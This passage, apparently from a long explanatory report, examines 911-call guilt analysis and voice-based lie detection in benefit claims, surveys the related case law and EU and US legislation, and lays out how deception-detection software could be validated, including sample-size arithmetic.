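Judgments about guilt can influence an investigation even when they serve only as leads, which is how supporters of the method often describe its results. In the 2025 experiment with police officers, these judgments influenced the questions the officers would ask the caller next. In Washington state, a mother whose baby had stopped breathing in his sleep began her 911 call with "hi". A detective who had just taken Harpster's class reported this to his supervisor, who reclassified the death as suspicious. Three pathologists could not call the death a homicide from the physical evidence. One of them, whom the police had hired, changed his finding to smothering after the police told him about some of the mother's statements.

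Prosecutors charged her with second-degree murder, which carries a maximum sentence of life. She accepted a manslaughter conviction in a plea deal, without admitting guilt, and served about two years. Whether or not she harmed her baby, the pathologist's new opinion was no longer independent of the detective's, although a jury would probably have treated it as confirmation.

A program trained on Harpster's calls and labels would have the same problem, because it would learn which callers the police and courts had disbelieved. It might well be more consistent than the officers in the 2025 study, who couldn't agree on which signs were present, but it would misjudge the same kind of caller in every city that bought it. It would also cost almost nothing to run on every call, including calls from people no detective would have suspected.

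If the developer instead trained the program on officers' verdicts, it could look accurate. All the signs on the scale predicted those verdicts, so a program that counted them would often agree with the officers and share their errors.

### Who is likeliest to be misread

Researchers have measured some differences in how much suspicion callers attract. Other differences are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them on emergency calls.

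The best evidence concerns people who sound calm. In *Failing to Express Emotion on 911 Calls Triggers Suspicion Through Violating Expectations*, Salerno, Bean and colleagues (2025) played recordings of callers reading the same script with different amounts of emotion. Members of the public and police officers were more suspicious of callers who showed little emotion. The police were also suspicious of moderately emotional callers, so only those who sounded very upset avoided suspicion. Sanford (2026) reports in *This Police Method Is Used to Infer Guilt From 911 Calls* that the pattern also appeared with real calls, whether a court later convicted or exonerated the caller.

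People in shock often don't sound upset. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that victims of violence often describe it in a flat voice. Police thought Gary Gauger's voice was too flat when he called 911 about his parents' deaths, and he later made a false confession. Salerno and colleagues' experiments show which callers make listeners suspicious, but they don't measure how often that suspicion leads to a wrongful arrest.

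In the same programme of research, Bean and colleagues found that police officers were more suspicious of male callers than of female callers who read the same script, while members of the public were not. The officers' greater suspicion of men was therefore not a response to what the callers said.

The evidence is thinner for other groups:

- Autistic people. Robert Roberson has spent more than two decades on death row in Texas after his daughter's death. Medical staff and investigators took his lack of visible emotion as evidence of guilt, and doctors diagnosed autism years after his conviction. He has always maintained his innocence. One contested case shows how a misreading could happen, but it can't show how common such misreadings are.
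- People speaking a second language. The scale counts awkward phrases, unintelligible comments, "Huh?" and "I don't know" as signs of guilt. Someone who struggles to follow a dispatcher's English will probably produce more of all four. Harpster's sample was far too small to allow for dialect, education or upbringing, and no study appears to have measured the effect.
- Members of stigmatised groups. Salerno and colleagues note that people of colour face more suspicion and more wrongful convictions in general. They didn't know the race of the callers in their own studies, and most of their participants were white, so they couldn't test whether the same flat voice draws more suspicion to a black caller.
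- Anxious people. The Conversation's *Sounding like a liar doesn't make you a benefits cheat* points out that an honest claimant may sound tense for fear of losing her benefits. Some potential claimants whom Adams and colleagues interviewed for the British benefit trials expected their own nerves to get them a high-risk rating. No one has measured whether they were right.

The benefit trials could have provided some of the missing evidence, but councils usually left out some claimants, including elderly people, people from abroad and people with a learning disability or mental health problem. The results therefore contain no error rates for the people whom the software might have misjudged most often.

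### The claimants nobody interviewed

Adams and colleagues were supposed to find out whether voice analysis deterred people with valid claims from claiming, but they couldn't find enough people whom the system had rated high-risk and investigators had then cleared, or enough people who had given up their claims after the call.

The claimants Adams and colleagues interviewed were mostly content, and none said the software would stop them claiming in future. But the system had cleared all of them, and most hadn't known that it was analysing their voices. Several said they would have been anxious if they had known. They felt strongly that people should still be able to claim by post or in person. Adams and colleagues suggested that the claimants they didn't interview might have had a worse time, but the trials did not record those claimants' experiences.

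The extra checks that followed a false flag could delay a claimant's help with her rent. Someone who hung up early had 28 days to send in information, or the council would cancel the claim. An honest person who missed this deadline could lose her benefit without any official deciding that she had lied, and no count of false accusations would include her.

False suspicion may also make people reluctant to ask for help again. Salerno fears that if the public learns how police use these calls, "people are going to stop calling 911 to help others". The worry is reasonable but is still only a prediction. Measuring the effect would mean finding people who had decided not to call, who would be even harder to trace than the missing benefit claimants.

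### Protection under the law

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't ban lie detectors in general, but its definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A program that listened to an employee and judged whether she meant to deceive would therefore probably be illegal. The ban doesn't protect a customer or benefit claimant, even one on the same call.

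The Act classes lie detectors for police, border and asylum authorities as high-risk systems, along with systems that help decide who gets public benefits. Their developers will have to manage risks, document the systems' accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties, the strictest for automated lie detectors, were due to start in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* confirms that the delay covers emotion recognition and recruitment systems.

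The Act also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. The amendments did not postpone this duty, judging by the summary from the Portuguese law firm VdA. The duty doesn't cover systems that the law allows authorities to use to detect or investigate crime, where a warning would matter most to an honest suspect. A language model that only reads a transcript uses no biometric data, so the emotion recognition rules probably don't apply to it, although the high-risk rules may.

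American law protects employees from lie detection better than it protects anyone else. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking staff or job applicants to take a lie detector test and from punishing those who refuse. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and similar devices for judging honesty, so it could also apply to newer software. It exempts government employers, so the Pentagon can test its own staff. It has narrower exceptions for some security and drug companies, and it lets other employers use a polygraph, but no other device, when they investigate a theft. An employee whose employer breaks the law can sue. The Act does not cover customers, benefit claimants or people who call the police.

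Massachusetts has a broader law that covers any device or written examination that purports to help detect deception, whether or not it works. Employers must print a notice about the law on their job applications. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, a job applicant argued that the drugstore chain's recorded video interviews broke this law because software allegedly scored applicants' facial expressions, eye contact and voices. In February 2024, a federal judge refused CVS's request to dismiss the case, without deciding whether the software was a lie detector.

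Britain is outside the AI Act. An article in Local Government Lawyer questioned whether councils' use of voice analysis complied with data protection law.

### Getting a verdict reversed

US courts are supposed to keep unreliable science from juries. Under the Daubert standard, which federal courts and most states use, a judge considers whether researchers have tested and published a method, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use and whether scientists accept it. Derrig argues that 911 call analysis fails on every point. Judges in Alabama and Nevada refused to admit it. A Michigan judge accepted it from a detective in the trial of Riley Spitler, a 16-year-old who said he had shot his brother by accident. The judge cited the state police standards commission's recognition of Harpster's course, but an official there told ProPublica that the commission only funds courses and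 approves up to ten a day. An appeal court threw out Spitler's murder conviction. He was resentenced for manslaughter and left prison in 2020.

Spitler could appeal on this point because the prosecution had openly presented the detective as an expert. Harpster advises prosecutors to avoid that. They can instead ask ordinary witnesses what seemed odd about the call, and repeat the checklist's signs in their opening and closing speeches. One prosecutor described this as "getting creative" without calling it science. In many states prosecutors don't have to tell the defence about their dealings with Harpster if no expert testifies, so a defendant may never learn that anybody used the checklist.

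After ProPublica's reports, a network of elected prosecutors asked its members to review old cases, and North Carolina's public defence office warned lawyers to watch for the method. ProPublica then contacted about 50 agencies with links to Harpster's training. Eleven replied, either distancing themselves from the training or playing down its role. The Illinois State Police said its leaders knew of nobody with the training, until reporters sent them the attendance lists.

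Research since then has damaged the method more than the courts have. Derrig reports that the American Psychological Association responded to the 2025 studies by calling the scale "not a valid tool" for detecting guilt. In August 2025 the Ford School brief recommended that legislatures ban it from trials, review past convictions and punish prosecutors who knowingly use it. Sanford reports that police departments were still paying for the training in June 2026, after at least eight studies had failed to support the method. Salerno wants the classes to stop and the organisations that accredit police courses to check whether the methods work.

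Past convictions involving 911 call analysis are hard to find and review, because searches of national court records turn up almost nothing and police departments don't keep track of its use. ProPublica found its 100 cases by sending more than 80 requests for public records, and many of the leads came from thank-you emails that police and prosecutors had sent to Harpster.

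## What validation would have to show

Harpster's checklist reached police departments long before any independent researcher had tested it. The National Research Council recommended an independent scientific evaluation of any method of detecting deception before agencies rely on it. It expected vendors to cite good results on one sample of people as proof that a technique works in general.

A test can justify relying on a system only for a particular use. Suppose a benefit office wants software to pick out callers who lie about living alone, so that staff can ask them for documents. The test design below combines proposals for lie detection with standards for forensic and medical tests. None of the systems described so far has gone through all of it.

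### Fixing the question in advance

The office first writes down what counts as deception. Here it means claiming to live alone while believing that, under the benefit's rules, one doesn't. A flag on a claimant who has misunderstood the rules and believes the claim is true is therefore a false positive. The National Research Council found no clear and stable criterion for judging security screening in any federal agency that used the polygraph. Success sometimes meant catching major violations and sometimes getting any admission, however minor.

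The office also decides which callers the test will cover, what score triggers a flag, what staff will do after a flag and which results would count as failure. Filing a dated plan with an outside registry before seeing any results is called preregistration. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts the practice to systems that learn from data. In this version, researchers file one plan before training, covering the outcome, the data, the measures of success and the simpler methods the system will be compared with. They file a second plan before the final test.

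Hofman and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a study of how often people re-post messages on social media. With the same data and model, they could report nearly 100% accuracy at predicting whether a message would get ten re-posts, or report explaining only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. Few messages reach ten, so predicting that a message won't is nearly always right. Overall accuracy could mislead in the same way for the phone line, so its plan should commit the office to reporting sensitivity and the false-positive rate instead.

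### Finding out who lied without the software's help

During the test the software scores every call, but nobody at the office sees the scores. An outside evaluator selects callers, some flagged and some not, for a full investigation. Investigators who don't know which callers were flagged check tenancy records, interview the callers and visit their homes. Two of them separately judge each claim to be true, an honest mistake, a deliberate lie or impossible to classify.

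True claims are the easiest to label, because nobody has to guess at the speaker's intentions. If a woman does live alone, she was almost certainly not lying when she said so. The false-positive rate can therefore be estimated more reliably than the sensitivity, which depends on separating lies from mistakes.

The evaluator also has to report the unclear cases. In its 2016 standards for forensic methods such as fingerprint comparison, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) imagined a method that gives 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false matches and no correct results. Its false-positive rate is 1% if the inconclusive answers count and 100% if they don't. The phone line's evaluator could calculate the results three ways, with the unclear callers left out, all counted as honest, or all counted as liars. If the office's decision depends on which calculation it uses,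 the study hasn't settled the question.

Complaints and appeals cannot replace these investigations. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that its error rate was one in 11 million, because it had made 11 million identifications and knew of one mistake. PCAST pointed out that this assumes every mistake was discovered. A benefit office that counted only successful appeals as errors would be making the same assumption.

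A second kind of evidence can come from volunteers whom the evaluator randomly assigns to lie or tell the truth about their households when they ring the line among the real callers. The evaluator can be nearly certain which volunteers are lying, but their income isn't at stake. If the software catches lying volunteers but not lying claimants, it may have learned how people sound when they act. If it catches claimants whom investigators judged to be lying but misses lying volunteers, real lies may be easier to detect, or the software and the investigators may distrust the same kinds of people.

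### Freezing the system

The developers finish the software using older calls and then have to freeze everything that affects a verdict. This includes the threshold, the program that turns speech into text and, for a language model, the exact instructions, since changing them can greatly change how many people the software flags.

Loconte and colleagues suggest testing a frozen model on newly collected data and publishing a model card for it, a short document describing the data, training, evaluation and the settings the model is meant for. For the phone line, the card should also identify who decided which training calls were lies and which groups had too few callers for a useful test.

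The test uses calls to the same phone line, taken in the order they arrive after the freeze, so that liars and bad connections are as common as in real use. The developers get one attempt because, as Hofman and colleagues explain, if researchers see a disappointing result, adjust the model and test it again on the same data, the new figure is no longer an unbiased estimate. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping the investigators' findings secret and accepting only the software's verdicts, as organisers of machine learning competitions do.

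PCAST wanted people with no stake in the outcome to conduct or oversee validation studies, and separate groups to reach similar results. It also wanted the data to be available to other scientists. An office can't publish recordings of people discussing their households, but it could let approved researchers study the recordings on its premises.

### How many callers to investigate

Suppose 10,000 people call during the test and 200 of them lie. The software flags 316 callers, of whom 120 are lying and 196 are honest. Investigators check all 316 and find that 38% of the flags are correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 43%.

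To find the sensitivity, evaluators also need to know how many liars were among the 9,684 callers the software didn't flag. Investigating all of them would cost too much, so the evaluators check a random sample. If they check 1,000 and find 8 liars, there are probably about 77 among all the unflagged callers, which would mean the software caught about 61% of the liars. But the number of missed liars could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 152, so the sensitivity could be between 44% and 78%. Checking 3,000 unflagged callers would narrow this range to about 50% to 70%.

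Finding no liars in a small sample of unflagged callers would not show that the system had missed only a few. Even if 300 unflagged callers all turned out to be honest, as many as 97 liars, nearly half of the total, could remain among the other unflagged callers.

### Showing that false flags are rare

That figure of 97 comes from a simple rule, which also shows how many honest callers a test needs. If the software flags a share p of honest people, the chance that n honest callers all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on the false-positive rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

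(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

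| Honest callers tested, none flagged | The false-positive rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the software wrongly flagged 1% or more of honest callers, 300 honest callers would all pass no more than one time in 20. This calculation assumes that the callers resemble the people the software will later be used on, and that they are independent, since ten calls from one person provide little more evidence than one call.

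In the example, a system with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 98 honest people along with the 120 liars. At 0.1%, it would flag about 10 honest people.

Three hundred callers is also a minimum, because it allows for no false flags. Software with a true rate of 0.5%, half of what the office will accept, would flag at least one of 300 honest callers 78% of the time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the rule is no longer simple once an event has occurred. With one false flag, the office needs about 470 honest callers to show a rate below 1%, and with two it needs about 630. The office would need about 2,000 for software with a true rate of 0.5% to have a four in five chance of passing.

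### Groups who might sound deceptive

These numbers apply separately to every group that the software might misjudge. If people who stammer make up 1% of callers, a sample of 10,000 will include only about 100 of them. Even if the software wrongly flagged none of those 100, its false-positive rate for people who stammer could still be 3%. The evaluator would have to recruit more people who stammer.

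The groups should include people speaking a second language, people with the main regional and foreign accents, and people with disabilities that affect speech, hearing, memory or emotional expression. Ten groups would require at least 3,000 honest callers, and more realistically 20,000, but fewer if some callers count towards several groups.

The effect of distress is harder to test because distressed callers aren't a fixed group. The evaluator could ask callers afterwards how upset they were, and could recruit honest claimants who had recently lost a partner or received an eviction notice. If the software flags honest callers more often when they are more upset, the office will know that the software reacts to distress as well as to lies.

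If the office can't test the software on enough people from some group, it shouldn't use it on that group. It also has to make sure people in that group don't get slower service as a result, since the British councils fast-tracked only callers whom the system had cleared.

Medicine has a reporting standard that covers much of this. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes a checklist developed in consultation with more than 240 people. Its items include the threshold, confidence intervals, the handling of unclear results, commercial interests, and any checks for bias. But *TRIAGE* reports that papers on diagnostic AI often leave out thresholds, results for subgroups and uncertainty. One study's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence)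 checklist* has no entry for the intended sample size or for checks on bias. The researchers may have done that work anyway, but an office buying software should ask about any item left blank.

### People who are trying to pass

Ordinary callers may not know that software is judging them, and those who find out will adapt. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had a language model rewrite invented life stories to seem true. They concluded that easily available models can help anyone fool both human judges and classifiers, and that the effect depends on whether the rewriting is tailored to the human or classifier judging it.

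An evaluator could pay volunteers a bonus for lying successfully and randomly assign them to three levels of preparation. One group gets no help, another learns what kinds of signs the software uses, and the third can practise with the software and have a language model write their answers. The evaluator would then report sensitivity separately for each level, because an average would depend on how many volunteers had prepared, and nobody knows how many real liars will prepare.

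Some honest volunteers should prepare as well, because honest people who expect suspicion also rehearse. The National Research Council could not tell from the evidence whether innocent people improve their chances of passing a polygraph by using countermeasures. If rehearsal makes honest callers sound deceptive, the software will wrongly flag them because they prepared.

Publishing such results might teach liars how to pass. The National Research Council acknowledged this risk but warned that secrecy would limit the number, and probably the quality, of the scientists who could study the problem. The evaluator could publish the error rates immediately and give the details of what worked only to the office and approved researchers.

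### Doing better than a simpler check

Software can pass all of these tests and still add nothing to what the office already knows. The National Research Council found essentially no evidence on whether adding polygraph testing to other methods improved predictions.

The fairest comparison gives each method the same callers and the same number of flags. Choosing 316 of the 10,000 callers at random would find about 6 liars. A rule that picks addresses with a second registered adult might find 110 (an invented figure). If the software finds 120 liars and the rule also finds 95 of them, the software adds only 25, and the office can decide whether finding those 25 justifies the extra honest people it flags. Medical researchers have a similar concern about bias when they compare tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes a tool for judging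 such comparisons, which covers whether researchers allocated patients to tests fairly and whether the people who read one test's result knew the other's.

The office could also compare the software with a version whose alerts go off at random, without handlers or callers knowing which version was running. If handlers find as many liars with random alerts, the benefit comes from handlers listening more closely or from callers fearing the machine. The National Research Council suggested a bogus polygraph as a comparison for the same reason.

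### Testing the staff along with the software

Staff can overrule an accurate verdict or accept a false one, so validation would have to test the whole procedure, including what staff do with the verdict. For AI in medicine, Vasey and colleagues (2022) recommend a small live evaluation before any large trial, partly to learn how people use the system. They note that many tools had done well in tests before being used with patients, but few had yet been shown to benefit patients.

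For the phone line, a few handlers might use the software for a month while investigators checked all their decisions. If that went well, the office could randomly assign some branches to use the software and others to use the same script without it. Assigning whole branches is better than assigning individual calls, because a handler who has learned to distrust pauses will probably still distrust them when the software is off.

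The trial should count how many liars are caught and how many honest people are wrongly accused once a member of staff has reviewed each flag. It should also count late payments, abandoned claims and people who stop calling, because accuracy figures don't measure these harms. PCAST warned that examiners in fingerprint studies knew they were being tested, so they might err more often in real cases. Mixing the volunteers' calls into the normal queue reduces this problem.

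*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) is a standard for reporting medical trials that involve AI. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the items it added include the version of the algorithm, how people interact with it and an analysis of its errors.

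### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version the evaluator tested. If the office rents a language model and the provider replaces it, the old false-positive rate may no longer apply, even if the new model is better at most things. The contract should require the provider to keep the tested version running until the office has tested its replacement.

The evaluator can keep a store of investigated calls and run each new version of the software on them. A small sample of fresh calls may be enough if no verdict changes, but the test has to start again if many change. Developers who see the results of each run can gradually fit the software to the stored calls, so the evaluator has to replace some of them regularly.

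A model that isn't updated can also become less accurate as liars learn to pass it or different people start making claims. The office should therefore keep investigating a random sample of flagged and unflagged callers for as long as it uses the software.

### Could any system pass?

One could object that these requirements amount to a ban because no lie detector could meet them. Brennen and Magnussen write that no widely applicable method comes near "beyond reasonable doubt", and that in most countries even an 80% accurate method would not be enough on its own for a conviction. A vendor might say that the cost of meeting the requirements alone would keep useful tools off the market.

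A government department could manage the number of investigations needed to measure sensitivity. Measuring it to within about 10 percentage points took 3,316 investigations in the example, and the British voice analysis trials checked more than 5,600 unflagged callers alone. Each investigation would take longer than those checks, though, because it would also have to establish intent. Testing every group of honest callers would cost more.

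Some forensic methods have also passed such a test. In one study, 169 fingerprint examiners judged pairs of prints from a set of 744, and PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid largely because of that study and one other. It reported that the false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in the other. Bite-mark comparison failed the test. Fingerprints are easier to test than lies because researchers know which finger left each print, but these results show that strict standards can separate better methods from worse ones.

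The requirements should depend on what happens when a system flags someone. PCAST said that a forensic method's false-positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps considerably lower. *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule (2017)* noted that the panel had hardly explained this figure, and a response published by the US Department of Justice complained that it lacked any justification. PCAST's addendum said that the acceptable error rate depends on context. Similarly, CREST's *Which lie detection tools are ready for use* considers strategic use of evidence ready for police interviews, but that doesn't settle whether it is reliable enough for use on a phone line.

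The limits below are examples of what an office or company might choose, apart from the last, which follows from the arithmetic.

| What a flag triggers | False-positive rate to show | Honest people or calls needed in each group, if none are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A warning to a phone's owner | Below 3% | 100 |
| A request for documents | Below 1% | 300 |
| A criminal charge | Below about 0.012% | About 24,000 |

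If the software warns its owner about suspected scam calls and has a 3% false alarm rate, someone who gets 20 legitimate calls a month from unknown numbers would see about seven false warnings a year. That is annoying, but she can hang up and ring her bank on the number printed on her card. The developer should report false alarms separately for the legitimate callers whom scammers imitate, and the software should show the reason for each warning. A trial with home visits would be excessive. The software should not end the call itself, because the owner couldn't correct a mistake.

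A claimant who has to find her tenancy agreement loses some time, and may lose money if her payments stop while she looks for it. The office should therefore test the software on each group of claimants, compare it with a simple record check, and keep paying her in the meantime. If the office already asks all 10,000 callers for documents, using the software to select only 316 of them would spare most honest callers the trouble, even with a false-positive rate of 2%, but 80 liars would no longer have to produce documents.

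Suppose prosecutors would use the software to support a criminal charge only if 99 out of 100 flagged callers were guilty, and it still caught 60% of the liars. It could then flag only about one honest caller in 8,000. To show this, a study would have to test about 24,000 honest callers from every group without the software flagging any of them, and one in 100 of the people it accused could still be innocent. Since tenancy records and witnesses are available, it is hard to see why anyone would pay for that study. Prosecutors should have enough evidence for a charge without the software's verdict, and should tell the defence if anyone used it.

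This approach works only if the consequences of a flag stay the same. A flag that prompted a request for a tenancy agreement can remain in a claimant's file, where a fraud investigator may read it two years later as a sign of dishonesty. The office could delete each flag once the documents arrive. Keeping the flags for investigators would be a new use and would need its own test.
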